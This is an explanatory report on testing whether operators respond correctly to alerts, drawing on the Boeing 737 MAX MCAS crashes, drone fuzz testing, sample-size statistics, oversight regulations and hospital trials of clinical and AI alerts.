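Past incidents supply good test cases, but an organisation also has to find out how often its own operators choose correctly before it depends on them. Engineers doing a safety assessment may instead list the ways a machine can fail, assume that a trained person will respond correctly to each failure, and rate the danger on that basis. If people respond incorrectly, the rating is too low, and an accident may be the first sign of the error.

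### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing made this kind of assumption about the 737 MAX, an airliner involved in two fatal crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a wrong sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

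Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. The software moved the stabiliser when either of two sensors showed too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches, and then they had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

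According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and follow the procedures they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

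When Boeing put pilots in a simulator, the engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the sensor fault that could make MCAS move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. On the real flights, the faulty sensor's reading also set off the stick shaker on the captain's side, along with alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Most of these alerts suggested a problem somewhere other than the stabiliser.

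Three crews faced this combination, because the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight.

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches. The captain turned the system back on, saw the problem return, and cut it out again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed |
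| Ethiopian 302 | Countered the first two movements, the first only partly, then apparently used the cutout switches and later turned them back on | Crashed |

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew found the right response, but only after several movements.

The Ethiopian crew seem to have chosen the right switches, but the aircraft was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they apparently restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. Even a crew that knew this instruction would have had a strong reason to break it, because the column was so heavy to hold.

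The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It also concluded that manufacturers needed a standard way to check their assumptions about pilots, and that aircraft should show crews more clearly which action to take first. The NTSB wrote this while the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries were still under way, so its conclusions concern the assessment process more than the full causes of the crashes. A realistic test with pilots might have persuaded Boeing to remove the worst feature of the design, which let one bad sensor lower the nose repeatedly.

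The process had long had this weakness. In 1996, an FAA team warned that the many secondary alerts after a major failure could hide the main one. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and found the existing qualitative methods not very satisfactory.

### Seven recommendations and what followed

The NTSB addressed seven recommendations to the FAA.

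| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it |
| A-19-13 | Develop sound methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
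| A-19-14 | Then write those methods into its rules and guidance |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that help pilots see which failure matters most |
| A-19-16 | Then require those tools on airliners |

The FAA has done the most about the MAX itself. Before letting the aircraft fly again in November 2020, the agency required new software that compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It also required simulator training, which airline pilots of varying experience had first tried.

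In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, starting two years later, barred the FAA from certifying new airliner types unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritize corrective actions. Congress later exempted designs already under review, including two versions of the MAX, and required extra safety features on the MAX instead. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, mainly to address hidden failures that become dangerous when combined with others. None of these measures established the general method for checking pilots' responses that A-19-13 called for.

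### Testing a drone against its operators' mistakes

Small drones are much cheaper to test than airliners, so their developers can look for dangerous combinations early. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this that grew out of a mishap with one of the researchers' own drones. In spring 2023, the drone crossed its geofence, the electronic boundary of its permitted area, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, far above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary, had left the throttle in the wrong position, and was slow to step in. The researchers considered it short-sighted to blame the pilot and looked for mistakes that the drone could not tolerate.

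HIFuzz borrows from *fuzz testing*, in which programmers feed software many varied inputs to see what breaks it. HIFuzz varies what the operator does, such as changing the flight mode, moving the throttle or stopping the motors. It also varies the timing, the wind and the drone's settings.

| Level | Operator | Place | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that imitates a person | Simulator | 700 |
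| 2 | A person with a real hand controller | Simulator | 29 |
| 3 | A person with a real hand controller | Outdoors | 1 |

The 700 automatic runs covered less than half a percent of roughly 160,000 possible combinations. The researchers sorted the results into nine groups and picked 29 tests for people to repeat, favoring abnormal ones. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 problematic. Because the researchers chose the tests hoping to find problems, this proportion does not estimate how often operators get into trouble.

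Chambers and colleagues found problems that were specific enough to fix. In three tests, the operator pressed the switch that stops the motors. The drone landed at once in one test and flew back to its starting point in another. In the third, the onboard software competed with the operator for control, and the drone crashed. In such conflicts, the software had failed to detect that a person had intervened. Chambers and colleagues had not known that their drone could do this, and they compare it with the MAX pilots' struggle against MCAS.

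Another problem was that the drone would take off only with the throttle fully down, but anyone who later took control needed it in the middle to keep the drone from dropping. Pilots therefore had to move it during take-off, while watching several drones. They almost always remembered, but they often left it slightly off centre, and a small error could have large consequences. The researchers decided a reminder would not be enough and changed the software so the drone could take off with the throttle in the middle. If a test finds a step that people keep getting wrong, removing the step is usually better than training people to do it.

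Simulators also fail to reproduce some problems. For months, the team's drones had a fault that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

Two members of the research team carried out HIFuzz's level 2 tests, and a phone app told them what to do and when. The method can therefore show that a wrong action would be dangerous, but not how many operators would choose it. Chambers and colleagues plan to let people respond more freely to a wider range of emergencies.

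### How to test whether people choose correctly

A tester can learn what operators would do only by not prompting them. The alert should arrive unannounced during an ordinary task, as in the later training runs.

The organisation should write down the acceptable responses before anyone takes the test. The four HIFuzz reviewers initially disagreed about 12 of their 29 results, even though they could replay every flight. Judging a person's choice after seeing the outcome is even harder. The option table for the alert already contains most of what the tester needs.

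Noticing, understanding and choosing need separate scores.

| What to test | How to test it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Record the first word or action that relates to the alert | Assuming that someone who looked at the screen noticed the alert |
| Understanding | In some runs, pause the simulator, blank the screen, and ask what is wrong and what will happen next | Asking in every run, which teaches people to expect the question |
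| Choosing | Record the first option the operator commits to and whether it was still open | Giving credit because the drone happened to survive |
| Choosing when the problem is known | Tell the operator what is wrong and ask for a response | Reading out a list of options that the real display would not show |

The last row helps distinguish a poor choice from a poor understanding of the problem. In an invented example, operators notice the alert in 95 of 100 runs, understand it in 90, and choose correctly in 63. A test of reactions alone would show 95% success, but operators who understood the problem chose correctly only 70% of the time. If the same operators do no better when the tester tells them exactly what is wrong, a clearer description of the fault is unlikely to help. They need better information about their options or more practice in choosing. If they do much better, the alert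 may have been less clear than their answers suggested, or they may have run out of time to think.

The obvious response should be wrong in some test cases, as in a test for negative training. A useful check is to calculate what a person would score by following a simple rule and ignoring everything else. If the nearest landing place is right in 14 cases out of 20, someone who always flies there will score 70%, and would meet a 70% pass mark without ever checking the wind. That person would score zero on the other six cases, so those cases need their own pass mark.

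Test participants should be typical of the people who will answer the alerts. Developers know too much about the system, and volunteers may be unusually keen. A better sample comes from the staff rota and includes people who have not flown for a few weeks or are near the end of a shift. Participants should have as many colleagues with them as they do on the job. *How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026) cites NASA data in which 58% of people who reported drone incidents worked alone. If an operator normally has no colleague to catch a mistake, testing them with a second person will make them look safer than they are.

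Some runs should present several alerts at once. The most realistic way is to simulate a fault and let the machine produce the resulting alerts. The loose battery in the Poole accident also reduced the drone's top speed, so a tester who displayed only the battery message would repeat Boeing's mistake. If the simulator can't reproduce the fault, the tester can copy the sequence of alerts from a real flight log. Unrelated faults can also coincide, but there are too many combinations to test them all, so it makes sense to begin with alerts that a single fault can cause together.

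None of the test cases should have appeared in training. Someone who has already seen a case may remember the answer without knowing the reason for it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose operators face an alert in 30 independent trials and choose correctly every time. It is tempting to conclude that they almost never fail, but 30 trials can't show this. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

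(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After 30 perfect trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. If a fleet gets 200 such alerts a year, that would mean 20 wrong responses. With 300 perfect trials, the upper bound falls to about 1%, or two wrong responses a year. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 15% for 30 trials and 1.6% for 300.

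The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Ten people who each do 30 trials produce 300 results, but someone who misunderstands the wind will probably make the same mistake every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With 30 trials each and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 trials are worth about 44 and the upper bound is roughly 7%. In the extreme case, each person either knows the rule or doesn't, and repeating the test adds nothing. Ten people who all passed would then be compatible with about a quarter of all operators not knowing it.

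It is therefore better to test many people a few times each than a few people many times. An organisation with only a dozen operators can test them all, so it doesn't have to guess how untested colleagues would do, but it still can't be sure how each person would do on another day. The numbers also apply to each kind of case separately, so 300 trials spread evenly over ten different alerts give only 30 for each.

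At four minutes per trial, 300 trials take 20 hours of simulator time. A small company may not be able to afford this for every alert, so it could reserve the larger samples for alerts where a wrong response might kill someone. For the rest, 30 trials are still worth running because they will usually expose a common failure, although they won't prove that a failure is rare. If operators choose wrongly 20% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent trials is about one in 800.

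### What the law requires for airliners

The US rule on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, comes closest to covering response selection. It requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and "determine the appropriate actions, if any". Alerts must also be ones the crew can detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several come at once.

According to the FAA's guidance on the rule, aircraft procedures such as checklists normally define the right response, which is then part of pilots' training or "considered basic airmanship". A manufacturer can therefore cite the checklist, and the rule itself does not require anyone to show that ordinary pilots with the usual training choose the right response.

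A related rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires manufacturers to design systems and warnings to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. Their analysis must consider the warning cues and the corrective action the crew must take. The MAX assessment did this for the stabiliser movement but not for the other alerts that came with it.

### Training rules for drones flown beyond sight

In the United States, an operator who wants to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight generally needs a waiver or exemption. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these with standard permits and certificates. The rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The White House office that reviews regulations had had the final version since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA had published the proposal in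 August 2025, almost a year after the deadline for that step.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two main jobs under the proposal. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and proper staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones and step in if necessary, so they would answer the alerts. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Operators doing higher-risk work would need an operating certificate and a training programme.

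According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the FAA would have to accept this programme, and the operator would have to pass validation testing. The tests might or might not include an unannounced alert, depending on how the FAA ran them.

The more detailed requirements mostly cover training subjects and hours. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a flight coordinator would need at least five supervised hours on the make and model of drone, and five more every 12 months. In *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule*, Morgan lists emergency procedures and decision-making among the training subjects, with refreshers at least every 24 months. Morgan also expects new pilot certifications, which conflicts with the FAA's statement that neither job would require a pilot certification.

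A coordinator could complete all five hours without answering a single alert.

One part of the proposal could push companies towards better tests. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains that a company could not give a coordinator more drones than that person could safely manage, in emergencies as well as in normal flight. To find that limit, a company would probably need to present several drones' alerts at once and watch what people do, though it might rely on a ratio supplied by the manufacturer instead.

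European drone rules also leave much to judgment. They require operators of riskier flights to carry out a structured risk assessment, which includes the crew's training and competence. Ley and Carnaroli write that member states and individual operators still largely decide what counts as an operator fit for the job. They describe human factors rules for drone flying worldwide as "nascent".

### The EU AI Act

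The European Union's AI Act has broader rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

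An operator who receives an alert may know that landing now is right but lack the authority to abandon the job without a manager's permission. A test can include this situation by having someone play a client who wants the flight to continue.

Neither article sets a pass mark or says how to prove competence. A strict regulator could argue that an organisation can't know whether its staff are competent without testing them, while a lenient one might accept a certificate of attendance. The Act leaves drones and cars largely to their own product laws, so the articles matter more for hospital devices and for AI that helps run electricity, gas or water supplies.

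Organisations have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk duties on uses that the Act lists, such as running the electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports these dates, which come from an amendment in force since 27 July 2026.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI more generally. Its original wording, in force from February 2025, required providers and users of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such measures. Employers should check the amended text before relying on either version. Neither version would require an employer to show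 that people who have taken a literacy course will respond correctly to an alert.

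## Checking whether outcomes improve: trials in hospitals

Operators can pass a good test and still get no better results at work, because the alert may come too late or the right response may not help much. Airlines can hardly check this because accidents are too rare to show whether one alert works better than another. Hospitals treat thousands of patients with the same condition, and some die, so researchers can show an alert to the staff treating a randomly chosen half and compare deaths between the two halves.

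### Fetal heart alerts during labour

During labour, a monitor can record the baby's heart rate as a trace, and some patterns suggest that the baby is short of oxygen. Staff can then test a drop of the baby's blood, change the mother's drugs, or deliver the baby quickly.

Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested software that reads the fetal heart rate trace and gives a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how abnormal the trace is. They randomly assigned 47,062 women in the UK and Ireland to monitoring with or without the alerts, and analysed 46,042 of them. The software did not recommend any action. The researchers had staff trained to use it, but gave them no extra training in responding to an abnormal trace. Most maternity units did not assess whether individual staff could respond competently.

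The alerts did not detectably improve the babies' outcomes. The researchers counted deaths, brain injuries and certain long stays in a neonatal unit as poor outcomes. There were 172 with the alerts and 171 without them, or 0.7% in each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18% fewer poor outcomes with the alerts to 25% more. A sample of the children also showed no difference in development at age two.

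Staff behaved slightly differently with alerts, taking blood samples from the baby in 10.3% of labours, compared with 9.5% without alerts. Yellow-level abnormalities occurred 13% less often per hour in the alert group. This may be because staff had reduced drugs that were causing contractions too often, but the researchers have no direct evidence of this. The median time from the last red-level abnormality to the birth was 58 minutes in both groups.

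Brocklehurst and colleagues concluded that most of the preventable harm seemed to come from poor decisions after staff had recognised an abnormal trace, the same failure as in the drone operators' mistaken landings. They had expected to find that staff were missing such traces. A panel of specialists reviewed the worst cases to look for this failure. Of 71 babies with a poor outcome and signs of oxygen shortage in their blood, the panel judged that 27 had received poor care that probably affected the outcome. The proportion was about the same with alerts (14 of 35) as without (13 of 36).

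That is a small number of cases for such an important conclusion, and the reviewers knew that each baby had come to harm, which can make a decision look worse than it was. In a later analysis, *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018) found that the software had read the trace completely correctly in only 24 of the 71 cases. In 28 cases, they scored its reading at six or less out of ten, mostly because it had missed drops in the heart rate. So staff sometimes had no alert to respond to because the software had not detected the problem.

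Steer and colleagues still conclude that better recognition is not enough to reduce poor care. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that this imperfect alert did not help staff who had no new training in what to do next. A more accurate alert might have helped.

False alarms were common too. An expert checked the last red alert in 473 labours and judged that only 58% of these alerts showed a valid concern about the baby. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat. So a midwife who didn't hurry after a red alert may have been right.

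*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* (2025) raises another objection. The same staff treated both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at reading traces without them. Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen this, and reasoned that some people are poor at recognising patterns and would do better only while the alerts were on. Their reasoning weakens the objection, but nobody knows how many such people worked in these units.

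### Kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms at first, so staff often miss it, although a routine blood test can detect it. Many hospitals therefore introduced automatic alerts before anyone had shown that they helped.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for this condition on 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. For half the patients, a message appeared whenever a doctor or anyone else on staff who could order treatment opened the patient's record. The message linked to a list of low-risk tests but gave no recommendation specific to the patient.

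| Measure | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ordered a fluid drip within a day | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Staff ordered a urine test within a day | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Staff recorded the kidney injury | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| A kidney specialist saw the patient within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Kidney injury worsened, or patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |

Staff noticed the alert and did slightly more, but their patients did no better.

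The average hid a worrying difference between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the other group (8.6%). In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had not asked patients for consent because they thought the alert was very unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. They later wrote that this assumption was wrong.

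It is still uncertain whether the alert caused any deaths. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they thought of grouping them by teaching status only after seeing the results. But chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.003), and the death rate in those two hospitals before the trial was also 8.6%. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis that needs testing.

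They looked for a cause and did not find one. Extra fluid was an obvious possible cause, because it can help a dehydrated patient and harm one who already has too much. But adjusting for fluid barely changed the estimated increase in deaths, and neither did adjusting for drugs, specialist visits or the number of other alerts. These checks accounted for whether a patient received fluid, but not whether the patient should have received it. If staff gave fluid to the wrong patients and withheld it from others who needed it, the totals might look much the same. The researchers also suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important work or made them feel they had to do something.

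### Adding advice to the alert

In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) took the next step, testing alerts that pointed staff to an action by naming drugs that might be damaging the patient's kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, staff stopped such drugs more often when they saw the alert. In the alert group 10.0% of patients died, compared with 11.2% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

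Many patients need something other than stopping a drug, and Wilson suspected that staff did not know which tests and treatments to start, according to Newswise's *Yale study explores kidney team impact on acute injury care* (2024). *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested sending the alert to a "kidney action team" of one doctor and one pharmacist, which read the patient's record and wrote individual advice, usually within an hour. The trial covered 4,003 patients at seven hospitals.

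The team wrote advice for every patient before the researchers randomly chose the half whose staff would see it. The researchers could therefore measure how much of the advice staff would have carried out anyway. Within 24 hours, staff carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they could see and 24.3% of those they could not. The kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of cases where staff saw the advice and 18.4% of cases where they did not. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest a benefit.

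In Wilson (2025), *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, the results are divided by type of advice.

| Type of advice | Carried out when staff saw it | Carried out when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and monitoring | 30% | 16% |
| Drugs | 43% | 27% |
| Fluids | 30% | 28% |
| Potassium | 46% | 51% |
| Acid balance | 35% | 37% |

The advice led to more tests and drug changes, but made no clear difference to fluids, potassium or acid balance. Staff may have found it easier to order a urine test than to change their minds about how much fluid a patient needed. Staff called the advice helpful in 147 of 188 survey replies, though people who liked it may have been more likely to answer. In only 15 replies, staff said they had already thought of it.

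Other kidney trials have had similar results. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert combined with a standard set of treatments in 2,208 patients, half of whom received usual care instead. With the alert, staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did not recover better. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, used machine learning to identify high-risk patients and sent a kidney specialist to see them early. This did not help in a trial of 180 patients, and staff followed the specialists' advice less often than in usual care. Perhaps advice is less convincing when the patient does not yet look ill.

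Some evidence favors alerts. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found that kidney injury was less likely to get worse with alerts, but deaths were no lower.

### A sepsis alert that may have saved lives

The best counter-example is SCREEN, a trial of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It ran on wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or a changed mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (2021), the alert went to the patient's nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, and both a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

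All the wards began with the alert running silently. About every two months, the researchers made it visible in another randomly chosen group of wards, until all of them had it. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients. In-hospital deaths within 90 days were 15% lower with the visible alert, after adjustment for differences between wards and periods (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

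Without the adjustment, the death rate was about the same with the alert on (3.2%) as with it off (3.1%). Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because the alert was on mainly in the later months, when patients were sicker. For example, 11.8% of patients with the alert had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those without it. But a result that appears only after adjustment depends on the statistical model being right, and the pandemic made it harder to get the model right.

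Staff did respond. The table covers only patients who set off the alert, whether or not anyone could see it.

| Response | Alert visible | Alert silent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor acknowledged the alert | 72.3% | 12.7% |
| Lactate test (a blood test for severe illness) within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

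Some doctors acknowledged "silent" alerts because patients moved between wards, for instance.

These changes look too small to explain the whole benefit. The researchers estimated that the alert prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths among the 29,442 patients on wards where it was active. Yet only about 330 more patients received early fluids than would have at the silent wards' rate, and about 370 more received antibiotics. Those extra treatments would have to be remarkably effective to prevent 143 deaths. Either the alert also helped in other ways, or the adjusted estimate is too high. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* suggests that alerts may have improved communication between nurses and doctors.

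There were also signs of harm that counting only sepsis deaths would have missed. More patients started kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%), and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Calls to the emergency resuscitation team also rose.

### Alerts that use AI

AI alerts have reduced deaths in at least two randomised trials. In a trial in Taiwan, software read patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if a patient was at high risk of dying. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days with the warnings and 4.3% without them. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The reduction came mainly among patients the software had classified as high-risk,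 which is what we would expect if the warnings caused it.

This trial suggests that an alert doesn't have to name the action. The warning gave a risk, and doctors had to work out the reason and the treatment themselves. Only 39 doctors took part, so it is hard to know whether others would do as well.

The more recent trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered about 60,000 hospital stays. It tested CONCERN, which *Nurses as guardians of time* describes as a system that turns patterns in nurses' notes into a warning score. Patients whose teams could see the score had a 36% lower risk of dying at any given time, and a 25% higher risk of an unplanned move to intensive care. The extra moves may be how the system helped, because staff can move a patient before anyone knows exactly what is wrong.

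The favourable studies of 2026 are weaker evidence because they did not assign patients at random. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises work by Nahass and colleagues on an alert that calls the hospital's emergency team automatically, so ward staff do not have to decide whether to call. Deaths were lower and the team went out more often, but other improvements at the hospital could also have reduced deaths.

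In a Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), 2,906 patients set off an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 48% of them within 24 hours, and these patients had about half as many cardiac arrests as the rest. But patients were grouped by whether staff responded, so someone whose heart stopped before anyone could respond may have counted as not receiving a response. This would make responding look more effective than it was. There were also only about 46 arrests in total.

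In a second Korean study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), 6.7% of sepsis patients died with the system and 9.8% without it. Staff did not respond significantly faster with the system, so it is unclear how the alert could have caused the whole difference. A randomised trial should give a better answer. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for one, in which wards start using a cardiac arrest alert at different times.

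### What staff had to do after each alert

The alerts differed in how clear the next step was and how likely it was to help. The third column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Alert | Expected response | How well established | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal fetal heart trace | Decide whether the baby is in danger, then test its blood or deliver it | Quick delivery can save a baby short of oxygen, but it is hard to tell which babies need it | No difference |
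| Kidney injury | Find the cause and treat it | No single treatment works for all causes | No difference overall, more deaths in two hospitals |
| Kidney injury with individual advice | Follow the advice | Weak evidence for much of it | No difference |
| Possible sepsis | Examine the patient, test, and give antibiotics and fluids if needed | Strong for antibiotics, weaker for the amount of fluid | Fewer deaths after adjustment |
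| High risk of death on an ECG | Find out why | Depends on the cause | Fewer deaths |
| Heart attack on an ECG | Open the blocked artery | Very strong | Faster treatment |

The last row comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025), which describes a trial with 43,234 patients. Emergency patients waited a median of 82 minutes from arrival until doctors opened the artery when AI had read the ECG, and 96 minutes without it. Everyone involved already knew how to respond to a heart attack, so an alert could save time simply by making them aware of it sooner.

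Alerts seem to do best when they lead to a treatment that works, as one would expect. But six alerts are too few to prove this, and the warning about the risk of death does not fit the pattern well.

### Why an alert might make no difference

When an alert does not help patients, Wilson suggests asking four questions before concluding that staff need more training. Did staff already know about the problem? Do they care about it? Can they do something specific about it? Does doing it change what happens to the patient? He thinks kidney alerts fall short mainly on the last two.

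Staff may have ignored the alert. If so, they should have done the same things in both groups. In the kidney trials their actions differed, but only slightly. Even with the first kidney alert on the screen, staff ordered no urine test within a day for 83% of patients.

One possible explanation is that staff did not know what to do. The kidney action team told them, and they did more of what it recommended, but patients were no better off. Lack of knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless staff needed to understand the advice as well as read it. INFANT can't settle this for labour wards, because nobody in the trial received advice or extra training in how to respond.

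**Usual care may already have been good.** Staff who had not seen the kidney team's advice carried out only a quarter of it, so there was room for improvement if the advice was right. INFANT had less room for improvement because more than 99% of babies in both groups avoided a poor outcome. Even so, the panel thought better care would probably have helped 27 of the 71 babies it reviewed.

A trial may find no improvement because the treatment did not work, but this is hard to distinguish from staff doing too little. In the kidney team trial, staff carried out about 1.23 recommendations per patient when they saw the advice and 0.88 when they did not. The advice produced only 0.35 extra actions per patient, or about one for every three patients, and many were tests.

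A rough calculation shows how little the trial can say about the actions themselves. Its confidence interval for bad outcomes runs from 1.1 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more. If the advice affected patients only through the extra actions, the most favourable figure would be

1.1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 3 bad outcomes prevented per 100 extra actions

A doctor would stop a painkiller if that prevented three bad outcomes in 100 patients. The trial shows that the advice, as staff used it, did not noticeably help patients, but it does not show that the actions are useless. Wilson proposes a more careful version of this analysis to find which actions are worth taking.

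INFANT adds a fifth explanation, that the alert was often wrong. Training staff to respond to it would not make it more accurate, and might make them act on more false alarms.

Aklilu and colleagues' design separates these explanations best, because it shows what staff would have done without the advice. A trial with four randomly assigned groups could go further. The first group would get usual care, the second an alert, and the third an alert with advice. In the fourth, a separate team would carry out the treatment.

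| Which groups do better than usual care | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three | Staff had been missing the problem |
| Advice and treatment team | Staff did not know what to do |
| Treatment team only | Staff saw the advice but did not or could not carry it out |
| None | The treatment does not work, usual care was already good enough, or the alert is wrong |

The last row would still leave three possibilities. Researchers could narrow them down by checking how often the alert was right and how much of the treatment the usual-care group received.

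### What to record after introducing an alert

An organisation that introduces an alert can collect much of the same evidence without a trial of this size. It needs a record for every alert, including those nobody responded to.

| Record | What to write down | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The first action taken, or that there was none, and any reason given | Counting a click on "acknowledge" as a response |
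| Time to response | When the problem began, when the alert came and when the action began | Leaving out the cases in which nobody acted, which makes the average look faster |
| Appropriateness | Whether the action was among the acceptable ones for that situation | Letting the reviewer know how the case ended |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient, drone or plant, including side effects | Recording only the harm that the alert should prevent |

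For a drone's low-battery alert, an entry might read: "Alert at 22%, wind from home towards the field. Operator set off for home after 4 seconds. Field was the only option within the reserve. Landed at home with 4% left." The choice was wrong, but it would look like a success in a log with only the time and the outcome, because the response was fast and the drone survived.

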